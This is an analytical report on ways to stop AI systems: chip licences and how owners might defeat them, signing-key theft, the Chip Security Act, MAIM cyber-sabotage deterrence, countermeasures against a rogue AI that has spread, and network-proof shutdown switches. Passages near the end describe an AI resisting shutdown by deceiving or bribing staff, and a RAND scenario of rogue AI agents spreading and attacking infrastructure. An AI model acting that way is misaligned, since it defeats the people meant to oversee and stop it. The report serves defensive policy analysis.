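| Licences that unlock features of a chip | In commercial use, for example Intel On Demand |
| Software that verifies a chip's rough location | Prototypes on H100s |
| Guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure | Needs research and development |
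| Thousands of security blocks inside the chip | A published design |
| Licences that need several governments' approval | A concept with no prototype |

The commercial products make the whole system seem closer to ready than it is. Intel's customers have paid for a feature and have little reason to attack the chip that provides it. CNAS warns that manufacturers do not normally design such features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Barnett and colleagues give hardware-based controls their lowest rating for readiness but see no technical obstacle to data-centre-level controls.

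CNAS estimated that leading firms could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. According to Ansari, the new chips would then take about four years to spread widely enough. A serious effort that started in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Existing chips would be a problem even then. Petrie cites research finding that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. At that rate, chips without the switch would provide less than 4% of that computing power four years after all new chips started to include it. But that share would include every chip made before the change, and those chips could still run the models they run today.

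### Resisting the owner of the chip

A chip licence has to withstand attacks by the chip's owner, who can take the chip apart. Petrie's main case is a secret billion-dollar project to unlock more than 10,000 chips. A harder case is a government that openly attacks chips on its own territory.

An attacker could try to make a chip skip a licence check by disturbing it with a laser or a sudden change in voltage during the check. Petrie's blocks would check at random times, so one disturbance could not affect them all at once, and detectors could cancel a chip's remaining allowance. An attacker could also edit the circuits with a beam of charged particles, but the smallest parts of modern AI chips are too fine for most such tools, and the attacker would have to make thousands of edits on each chip without damaging the useful circuits nearby.

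If the sealed enclosure detects an intrusion, it erases the secret keys inside and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, because a hacker could otherwise use it to destroy a data centre's chips.

A saboteur at the factory might get around all of these defences by building in a hidden way past the licence check. Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing them with that design. This would reveal a change that affected every chip, but could miss one that affected only a few.

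Ansari doubts that any chip can withstand a determined state indefinitely and thinks designers should aim to make tampering detectable, as seals do for nuclear inspectors. CNAS also treats this as a useful intermediate step. It works if inspectors visit and governments respond to a broken seal. But a tamper-evident chip is a weak emergency off switch, because inspectors may discover the tampering only after the AI system has run for months without permission.

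### Nvidia's objection

Chip controls became a diplomatic problem in the summer of 2025. US Representative Bill Foster was planning a bill to track AI chips and possibly stop them from starting up in countries where the US bans their sale, according to PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*. The US had just let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China when China's internet regulator summoned the company to ask whether the chip contained a back door, or hidden way in (PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the regulator was concerned about "tracking and positioning" functions.

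Nvidia replied in August in both English and Chinese. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by its security chief David Reber Jr., denies that its chips contain any such features and argues that they never should. Its main points are:

- A built-in kill switch is a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".
- Nvidia's processors work in medical scanners, air traffic radar and other equipment that must not stop unexpectedly.
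- The US government tried something similar in 1993 with the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip to which it held spare keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the existence of government access undermined users' confidence.
- Features such as "find my phone" are not comparable, because the owner can choose whether to use them.

Nvidia had a commercial interest in reassuring Chinese customers, but its argument about single points of failure is sound. Everyone who depends on licensed chips would also depend on the licensing authority. An attacker who kept the authority offline for longer than a licence lasts would do more damage than any attack on a single data centre.

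The other points apply less well to a running licence. CNAS had already argued that chip controls need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. A running licence can be a published feature, and CNAS would apply it mainly to data centre chips, which would exclude most scanners and radars. In a 2024 paper, CNAS accepted that some designs would be undesirable, but gave Apple's Secure Enclave as an example of a good one. The Enclave is a protected part of iPhones and MacBooks that allows only legitimate operating systems to run.

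Hackers would also find a running licence harder to misuse than a remote off switch. With a stolen signing key, they could keep chips running but not turn any off. To cause an outage, they would have to block renewals until the licences expired, or break into the authority and destroy its keys. Nvidia already relies on a powerful central key. The H100 accepts only firmware with a valid signature, so someone who stole the firmware signing key might be able to install harmful firmware on these chips.

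China's concern is harder to answer, because a Chinese company has no reason to trust a switch that the US government or an American manufacturer controls, even if its design is public and technically perfect. Ansari calls this the main objection to remote disablement and rates it as politically speculative. Shared control might help, but so far it has only been proposed. In the meantime, insisting on licences would give China another reason to build its own chips, which would not need them.

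### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require chips to be tracked rather than switched off. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026 (wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*).

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that exported AI chips have some way of revealing whether they have been illegally diverted. An electronic location check would count, as would regular inspections of the buyer's site. Rehman objects that a buyer who knows the date of an inspection can move chips beforehand. An amendment Huizenga drafted for the House defence bill in June (House Rules Committee, 2026) begins with an official assessment of the possible methods.

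The bill would not create a kill switch. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the draft prohibits any feature that could disable a chip without due process and postpones stronger measures, such as slowing chips down, until officials have studied them.

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up.

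The chip signs its replies with its own private key, which Scher and Thiergart consider the main thing to protect. An owner who extracted the key could put it in another device near the server and send the chip abroad. A licence check needs no such secret, because it uses only the authority's public key.

The industry and its critics disagree on whether location checks are ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, who now supports the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this." He has nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to a request for comment (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026)). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backs the bill, points out that prototypes run on H100s,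 and Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, also mentions a demonstration. A prototype makes "infeasible" hard to defend, though it does not prove that the method would withstand smugglers on a large scale.

By December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. In July the Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026) had reported that the Senate's version of the defence bill would include it. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, says that on December 8 the House's version included the act and two other bills on chip exports, and that Congress was on track to pass them within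 days.

If the bill passes, it could help officials find exported chips, which is the first step in stopping an AI system abroad. They would still need a way to stop the system. The requirement does not cover chips that stay in the United States.

### If someone steals the signing key

A thief with the licensing authority's private key could sign a licence for any chip that contains the matching public key, and the chip would accept it as real. The thief would not have to contact the authority, so its records would show nothing unusual. Officials might find out only when they refused to renew a licence and the chip kept running.

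The authority could not change a stolen key as it would change a password. In Petrie's design, the matching public key is part of the chip's wiring, so neither the owner nor the authority can replace it. The licence would no longer restrain anyone with access to the stolen key until the chips were replaced.

Petrie suggests using a different key for each batch of chips to limit the damage from a stolen key. If a million chips were divided evenly among 100 keys, stealing one key would affect only 10,000 chips. This helps only if the authority stores the keys separately, because an intruder who gets into a vault holding all 100 could still affect every chip.

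The authority can keep its keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign messages without revealing the key. But an intruder does not need the key if the module signs whatever the intruder sends. The engineering workstation in the Triton case posed a similar danger, because it could sign programs for newer safety controllers. The authority therefore needs people, or a separate system, to check each request before the module signs it. People would not have time to check each request individually if a million chips needed a new licence every hour.

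Losing the key would be as serious as having it stolen. If an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would stop when their licences ran out, and nobody could start them again. Backups in several places reduce this risk, but each one gives a thief another place to steal the key from. Splitting control among several parties reduces both risks if a licence doesn't need every party's signature. If any three of five keys are enough to sign, the authority can still issue licences after losing two, and a thief would have to steal three.

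### When the mathematics fails

An attacker may not need to steal anything if the signature method itself is weak. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical flaws in some methods used to secure internet traffic. The flaws are as old as the methods. The companies named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

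The public therefore can't tell whether the weaknesses affect ECDSA, or digital signatures at all. But the announcement matters for chip licences because hardware lasts a long time. A website can change its cryptography with a software update, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. A chip with a fixed signature check can't be updated this way, so, as Ansari notes, the owner has to replace it if experts stop trusting the method built into it.

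The public key is safe to leave in each chip only because nobody can calculate the private key from it. If a mathematical shortcut made that possible, anyone who read the public key could issue licences for every chip that used it, even if the private key never left its vault. Dividing the chips among 100 keys would not help much, since the attacker could repeat the calculation for each one.

Firmware is easier to update, but the chip has to check that each update is genuine, usually with another signature. If that signature also used a weak method, an attacker could install false updates. Owners would have to switch to a stronger method before attackers learned to exploit the old one, but on some chips the first check depends on keys fixed at the factory.

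Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, which a large quantum computer could break, but he recommends adding blocks that use other methods, including quantum-resistant ones. Since the chip works properly only if all its blocks have valid licences, an attacker who broke ECDSA would still have to defeat the other methods. However, the authority would have to keep several kinds of key safe, and losing any of them could stop the chip.

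One of Petrie's alternatives uses no cryptography. The chip and the authority share 10,000 secret random bits, and each monthly licence must contain 50 of them that the chip picks at random. After 100 licences, an attacker who had recorded them all would know up to half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 needed to forge the next one. That means about 33 million guesses, which would take roughly a year if the chip allowed one guess a second. The scheme would slow an attacker down even if every signature method failed, but the secret bits are stored in the chip, and the owner may be able to extract them.

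The same concern applies to industrial equipment, because some of today's safety controllers will still be running in the late 2030s. A controller that checks signatures on its programs is only as secure as the signature method. Owners should ask the manufacturers which method each controller uses and whether that method can be replaced. Where it can't, a hardwired trip would still work, because it doesn't depend on a signature.

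## Cyberattack used deliberately to switch off AI

Chip licences, signed stop orders and shutdown buttons work only if the machines' owner consents to them or is legally bound by them. A government that fears a rival state's AI can't count on either. It could negotiate, or it could try to hack into the rival's data centres and shut the machines down.

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states will use cyberattacks to switch off rivals' AI, and that the threat of such attacks could help to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

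### The argument for MAIM

MAIM is about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning behind MAIM and answers its critics. A state with sole access to superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone else, and might even be able to disarm a nuclear power. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use the system peacefully, so they would treat the project as a threat to their survival and sabotage it. Because every state would expect this, none would make an open bid for dominance.

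The proposers think states will threaten sabotage whether or not anybody recommends it, and they want to make the threats more orderly. States would agree on a ladder of responses, from covert interference up to missile strikes as a last resort, and talk regularly about which projects they find intolerable. They would also allow inspections, build data centres away from cities, and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals became alarmed.

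Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack. MAIM threatens prevention, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They therefore reject criticism that measures it by the standards of nuclear retaliation. MAIM can still fail in its own way, because it rests on five premises:

1. Rivals can see a dangerous project in time.
2. They can sabotage it.
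3. The damage lasts long enough to matter.
4. Both sides understand what would provoke an attack.
5. Retaliation stays limited.

### Seeing the project in time

Spies can count data centres more easily than they can judge the AI progress made inside them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that chips and buildings are an unreliable guide to progress because a better algorithm can make up for less hardware. Arnold's example is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that cost much less to develop than comparable American models and surprised American officials and developers in January 2025. Arnold also expects progress to come in sudden jumps, to happen in many laboratories at once, and to be hidden by disinformation.

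A government could miss a dangerous project or sabotage a harmless one, for example by mistaking a national cloud computing programme for a bid for superintelligence. The first error corresponds to a failure on demand and the second to a spurious trip, though here a spurious trip could start a war.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose an intelligence agency watches 20 projects, one of which is dangerous. The agency has a 90% chance of recognising the dangerous one and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. On average it will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three will be false.

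Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and chip location checks would improve visibility. They are right about the race, but this doesn't support the premise, because a government still can't prevent what it can't see. The inspections need an agreement that nobody has reached. Even full access may not be enough. OpenAI could read all the records of its own tests in 2026 but still took more than two months to understand what its agents were doing.

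### Getting in, and staying in

Hendrycks and Khoja believe today's AI projects are easy to sabotage. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground, security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax", and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. A developer that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors.

Wildeford and Delaney are less sure in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They think cyberattacks alone may not stop a project, and that a determined government could spread its computing over many places or build in well-protected ones. The two views may apply to different years. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become very hard to hack, MAIM would have to rely on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

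Earlier attacks on industrial plants suggest that a state that wants to be able to sabotage an AI project in a crisis would also have to break in long beforehand and keep its access. The intruders in Ukraine and at the Saudi refinery spent months inside the networks before they struck. A routine software update or new servers can cut off that access, even if the defenders never notice the intruder.

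A threat to switch off a rival's AI by cyberattack is hard to believe because a government can't display a hidden foothold, as it could a missile, without losing it. The rival may doubt that the foothold exists, and the saboteur may not know whether it still works. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that a state without much confidence in its own attack cannot threaten one convincingly.

### How long the damage would last

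Owners can repair a data centre, rebuild it or move the work somewhere else, so whether the third premise holds depends on what the attack damages. The times below are rough estimates based on the work each repair involves.

| What the attack damages | What recovery involves | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Removing the intruders, reinstalling from clean backups, and resuming from a saved copy of the AI model | Hours to weeks |
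| Cooling or power equipment | Fitting spare parts, or ordering large equipment that manufacturers build to order | Days to weeks with spares; a year or more for a large transformer |
| Chips | Renting computing elsewhere, or buying new chips and rebuilding the servers | Weeks if the owner can rent; months to years if it has to wait for new chips |

Cyberattacks most easily cause outages, which are also the quickest kind of damage to repair. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine, for example, was over within hours. At Natanz, attackers destroyed machinery through its controls, but this took years of work and inside knowledge of the plant. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could delay the supply of the best chips for months or years. That would do far more lasting harm than a software outage, but a state could cause much of the delay with export bans instead of cyberattacks.

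Suppose a cyberattack hits an AI training run on day 50 of a planned 100. If the attack stops all the computers for 10 days, the run finishes on day 110, plus a few hours to redo the work since the last saved copy. If the attack permanently destroys half the chips, the remaining 50 days of work take 100, and the run finishes on day 150. But if the owner rents replacements after 20 days, the surviving chips will have done 10 days' worth of work by then. The other 40 days' worth proceeds at full speed, and the run finishes on day 110, as it does after the 10-day outage.

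A saboteur who wants to hold a project back for longer has to keep attacking. If each attack stops the work for d days and the project then runs for r days until the next one, the share of time in which it runs is

r / (r + d)

If each outage lasts 10 days, a saboteur who wants to keep a project running only 10% of the time would have to strike again about a day after each recovery. With 90-day outages, the saboteur could wait 10 days. Every attack also gives the defenders evidence of how the intruders got in and a strong reason to shut them out.

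Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in AI. If that is right, China would need 18 successful attacks of 10 days each to catch up, assuming its own work continued undisturbed. *Against racing to AGI* finds it implausible that deterrence would halt AI progress permanently, though it might slow the most advanced projects for a while. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will give states some years to agree on something more stable, but software outages would give them days or weeks.

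Sabotage that nobody notices could last longer. If someone silently corrupted a training run and the developer found out 60 days later, it would have to work out when the corruption began and go back to a copy saved before then. The Fast16 malware, which altered the results of calculations, shows that somebody had thought of this kind of attack by 2005. However, secret sabotage, such as Stuxnet, may delay a rival but can't deter it, because a developer that blames its own programmers for the trouble doesn't know it has been attacked.

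*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a study from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, can help identify which losses matter. It diagrams causes and effects at scales from a single cabinet of servers to a whole country's computing power. In this model, a country's AI capability grows until it runs short of something, such as chips, electricity, water, data or skilled workers. Investment relieves the shortage after a delay, which depends on what is short. A loss should therefore hurt most when the country was already short of what it lost and can't replace it quickly. A country with chips in storage because it lacks the electricity to run them could lose some of those chips and hardly slow down.

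Clancy and Naugle model both rivals the same way, with each trying to add to its own resources and reduce the other's. The means they consider include hacking, economic pressure, diplomacy and campaigns that stir up local opposition to new data centres. The model has no numbers yet, so it can't be used to estimate how long any particular attack would set a country back. They call it preliminary and plan to turn it into a simulation.

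### The drone strikes of March 2026

On March 1, 2026, while Clancy and Naugle were working on the study, Iran deliberately attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and debris from an intercepted drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Cloud services in the region failed. According to Georgia Tech, Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed that the data centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence activities. A month later, Iran named several American technology companies as targets and threatened to destroy Stargate, a $30 billion AI data centre in the Emirates, but did not carry out the threat.

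The strikes are evidence only about physical attack. Iran did not have to find a way into a network, stay hidden for months or keep its access. It also wasn't trying to stop an AI project, since the targets were commercial sites with many customers. Clancy and Naugle conclude more narrowly that cheap long-range drones can threaten very expensive buildings.

Wildeford and Delaney objected that governments see AI training as normal and missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable, so MAIM would need a large change in attitudes. The strikes show that at least one government doesn't share this view. But it acted during an open conflict, so the episode is little evidence of how a nuclear power would respond to such an attack in peacetime.

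### Knowing where the line is

AI progresses in small steps, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney ask at which step a rival is supposed to attack. A state could advance by what they call "salami slicing", in which no single step is large enough to justify a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a red line, an "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks a recursion might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. They reply that it would take months to years according to most projections. They add that a vague red line can still work, because no state has tested how severe a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

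The comparison is weaker than it looks, because both governments would know if a cyberattack blacked out a country, while a recursion would take place inside a company's computers. AI systems already help with AI research, and their share of the work could rise gradually from half to nearly all, so two governments could honestly disagree about whether a project had crossed the line. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that MAIM describes the rivalry correctly but doubts that it would be effective or stable in its original form. One assumption it singles out is that there is some level of progress that rivals can monitor and interrupt in time.

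A clear line would still deter only a state with something to lose by crossing it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses much the same thing whether it gives up its AI programme or has it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

The objection can be put as a sum. Let V be what a state expects to gain from reaching superintelligence first, L the extra harm it suffers if rivals sabotage the attempt, and s the probability that they succeed. Compared with giving up, racing pays if

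(1 − s)V > sL

If sabotage works nine times in ten, racing to build advanced AI is still worthwhile when the prize is worth more than nine times the extra harm from being sabotaged. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) assumes that the prize is world domination. The larger the prize, the more certain or harmful sabotage must be to deter racing, and a software outage is not certain to work and does too little harm.

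Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM helps even if it fails to deter, because the racing state has to spend heavily on protection and so makes slower progress. They also argue that a state which ignores repeated warnings and refuses to negotiate has shown its intentions, so its rivals can justify stronger action. Stronger action raises L in the inequality, but it also leads away from cyberattack and towards war, which the fifth premise is supposed to rule out.

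### Retaliation and the problem of blame

The victim of sabotage may hit back. Wildeford and Delaney say that under its 2018 nuclear policy, the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than provoke such retaliation. The United States could also reject MAIM by promising massive retaliation and protecting its data centres. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements.

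Hendrycks and Khoja expect that once governments understand what superintelligence could do, they will come to see a bid for dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They also say that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back, whoever the saboteur might be.

After an attack, the victim has to decide whom to blame, and a crisis exercise at RAND suggests how much depends on the answer. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which ran the same scenario four times from the spring of 2025. Across the four runs, 50 people played the president's senior national security advisers; 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts. In the first round, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26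 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move against Taiwan. If an AI system was responsible, they wanted to work closely with China at once to lock down networks. Smith and colleagues report that the players considered these responses mutually exclusive. The players did find some steps that made sense in every case, including strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

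The exercise exposes a gap in the reply about attribution, although it was not a test of MAIM and shows only how people reason about an invented crisis. If the United States lost a data centre to anonymous sabotage, it might retaliate against a country that had done nothing. A third country could exploit this by imitating one rival while attacking the other, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that advanced AI would make such imitation easier. To prevent misunderstandings, a saboteur would have to admit what it had done, at least privately, and that would expose it to retaliation.

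### When the AI has already spread

MAIM is aimed at projects that a rival can locate. In the second round of the RAND exercise, by contrast, the AI was already everywhere, and many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, another RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) looked at what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened human survival. Vermeer considered three measures that might work globally and left out local ones, such as cutting power to data centres.

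The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, because walls and surge protection would shield a lot of it, especially in large computing centres. In one rough calculation, covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 weapons. The pulse would also wreck the power supplies and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer thinks officials who know which machines to stop would do better to cut the power to a data centre or a region.

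The second measure is to shut down the internet so that copies of the AI can no longer spread or coordinate. The internet has few central points of failure, so a shutdown would require the cooperation or control of many organisations in many countries at the same time. Some traffic would probably continue, and a capable AI might manage without the systems that mainly help people navigate the network. Hospitals, banks and emergency services would lose connections they rely on. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

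The third is to release more limited AI tools against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes one kind that would copy itself and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and another that would find the rogue AI and delete it. If they worked, these tools would do less collateral damage than the other measures, but nobody has shown that they could defeat a sophisticated opponent. People might also lose control of them.

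Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing a crisis matters most. The analysis is preliminary and includes no tests, but the main obstacles don't depend on fine detail. Each measure either harms people about as much as it harms the AI or relies on technology that doesn't exist yet.

### Harder to sabotage, harder to stop

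Critics of MAIM often recommend resilience instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry better able to survive attacks, which would give rivals less reason to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. Hendrycks and Khoja see danger in resilience because a heavily protected project looks to rivals like a bid for dominance.

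American security policy increasingly aims to make data centres resilient because the government now depends on them. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls continuity of computing a national security priority. In Axios's *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), experts say the Pentagon and other security agencies have little spare capacity to replace a lost data centre, particularly in wartime. According to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, witnesses urged a House subcommittee to do more to prevent attacks on the sites.

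A data centre built to survive sabotage may also withstand a justified attempt to shut it down. How serious this problem is depends on how the site is protected and who wants to shut it down.

| Protection | Effect on a foreign saboteur | Effect on an operator who wants to stop the site | Effect on an outside authority without the operator's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger network security | Makes remote intrusion harder | None, if staff have a switch on site | Makes a forced remote shutdown harder |
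| Backup power | The site survives an attack on the grid | One more supply to switch off | Cutting the grid supply is no longer enough |
| Many separate sites | Losing one site does not stop the work | More switches to operate at the same time | Somebody has to find and enter every site |

Stronger network security takes almost no control away from the operator. It mostly takes power away from outsiders who would have to break in, including the operator's own government if it had been counting on hacking as a last resort. But anyone can exploit a weakness left open for a friendly purpose. Wildeford and Delaney think that China could probably steal an American AI model if it wanted to, and an intruder able to switch off a training run could often copy the model instead. Poor security might also help an AI system to get out. The case for leaving networks weak so that rivals feel safe is therefore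 poor, even on MAIM's own terms, since Hendrycks and Khoja also worry about losing control of AI.

Dispersal is harder to reconcile with control because it hinders legitimate operators as well as attackers. If a system runs at 20 sites and each has an independent 95% chance of stopping in time, the chance that all of them do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. One large site with good locks, spare parts and a few well-marked switches would be easier to stop than 20 small ones, but it would also be easier to bomb.

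### A switch inside the building

A foreign hacker can't reach a hand-operated switch inside the building, such as the emergency power-off button. A site with such a switch can therefore, it seems, have excellent defences against outsiders while someone inside can still stop it within seconds. Some players in the RAND exercise asked for shutdown switches built physically into machines for a similar reason, although they had robots and infrastructure in mind.

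This largely removes the conflict for an operator that wants to be able to stop its own AI, provided the AI has not spread beyond the sites with switches. It also helps a government that can send officials to those sites. It does not help when an operator refuses to act, and it does not help a rival state, which has no one on site.

Giving an inspector a switch as well could help if the operator is reluctant to shut down, provided that either of them could stop the site alone. Requiring both to approve a restart would prevent either from quietly turning it back on. A second switch would also lead to more unwarranted shutdowns, because a mistaken, bribed or hostile inspector could halt the site at any time. A company might accept an inspector with this power from its own government, but a government would find it much harder to accept one chosen by a rival, particularly if its armed forces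 used the same computers. An international team might be more acceptable, but a single member could still act for a rival.

Inspectors also need the host country's permission to be there. A government determined to keep its AI running could lock them out and have electricians wire around their switch in an afternoon. The switch would then have failed to stop the machines, but the expulsion would be a public act at a known time. That would give other states something closer to a clear red line than anything spies are likely to see inside a training run.

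People might not act on the warning. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years to respond but did not prevent the test. They might have much less time to respond to an AI project.

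## Designing a shutdown to withstand network attack

A switch inside the building protects people only if nobody can disable it over a network. Gruetzemacher proposes this as a requirement for all large-scale power generation and distribution, as an example that experts still need to refine. Under the proposal, people would keep a rapid physical shutdown that nobody can bypass "through cyber means alone", and a restart would require two people to prove their identity in person.

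Engineers can test a design against the requirement by assuming that an intruder controls every computer on the site and knows every password. Somebody in the building must still be able to stop the equipment, and the intruder must be unable to restart it. A red button that only sends a signal to a programmable controller fails this test. The requirement is about energy systems, but the test also suits an AI data centre.

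### Limits that apply to every attacker

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that defences against a superintelligent AI should rest on limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. These limits come from physics and from mathematics, such as calculations that would take any computer too long.

They illustrate the idea with Alice and Bob, who exchange a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan grows more capable, they move their keys offline, shield their equipment against stray radio signals and adopt encryption that resists quantum computers. Their last defence is a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message that they use only once. Alice encrypts each bit m with a key bit k:

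c = m ⊕ k

where ⊕ gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. For any encrypted text and any message of the same length, exactly one key connects the two, and every key is equally likely. The encrypted text therefore fits "run" and "off" equally well, and AIvan can't work out which one Alice sent.

Secrecy alone would not protect a stop order. If AIvan guessed that the message was "run", it could flip the right bits to change the message to "off" without learning the key. Alice and Bob would also need a way to detect changes, such as a signature.

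Physical limits are more useful for a shutdown. Software can't push current across an open switch, and it can't close a switch that has no motor, so somebody has to go there and close it by hand.

Critics reply that an AI could find someone to help it defeat a shutdown system isolated from the network. Stuxnet crossed the air gap at Natanz because people carried it in, and an AI could deceive or bribe a technician. In a series of role-playing games, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI that tried to persuade a human gatekeeper, using only text, to release it. He won some games and lost others.

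Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that attackers can get around technical defences by manipulating people, but point out that persuasion may fail and may expose the attacker. They recommend requiring several people to approve important actions. If a manipulator has a 30% chance of persuading any one person, the chance of persuading two is 9%, and in the other 91% of cases at least one person refuses and can raise the alarm. This assumes that the two decide independently, but one convincing fake call from their manager might fool both.

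The number of people required to take an action should depend on the action. If any of four staff can stop a site alone but a restart takes two, an AI resisting shutdown has to win over all four to prevent a stop, or two to reverse it.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater call their argument a hypothesis and do not promise perfect protection. Critics doubt that anyone could protect enough of the world's equipment in time. That objection is weaker for a single data centre, because its owner can choose the switches before construction starts.

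### How strong an attacker to assume

Tests of AI models give some idea of what an attacker can do over a network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack exercises. One of them, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial site. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack.

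An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower cyber range in April 2026. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version completed the range in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain.

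Newer models do much better against office networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The range simulates a well-protected company with no deliberately planted way in. It contains no industrial equipment, but the intruders at the Saudi refinery had to get through an office network before reaching the safety controllers.

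*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Saudi intruders took almost a year, but they were attacking a real company. Nobody was defending Zero Energy, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

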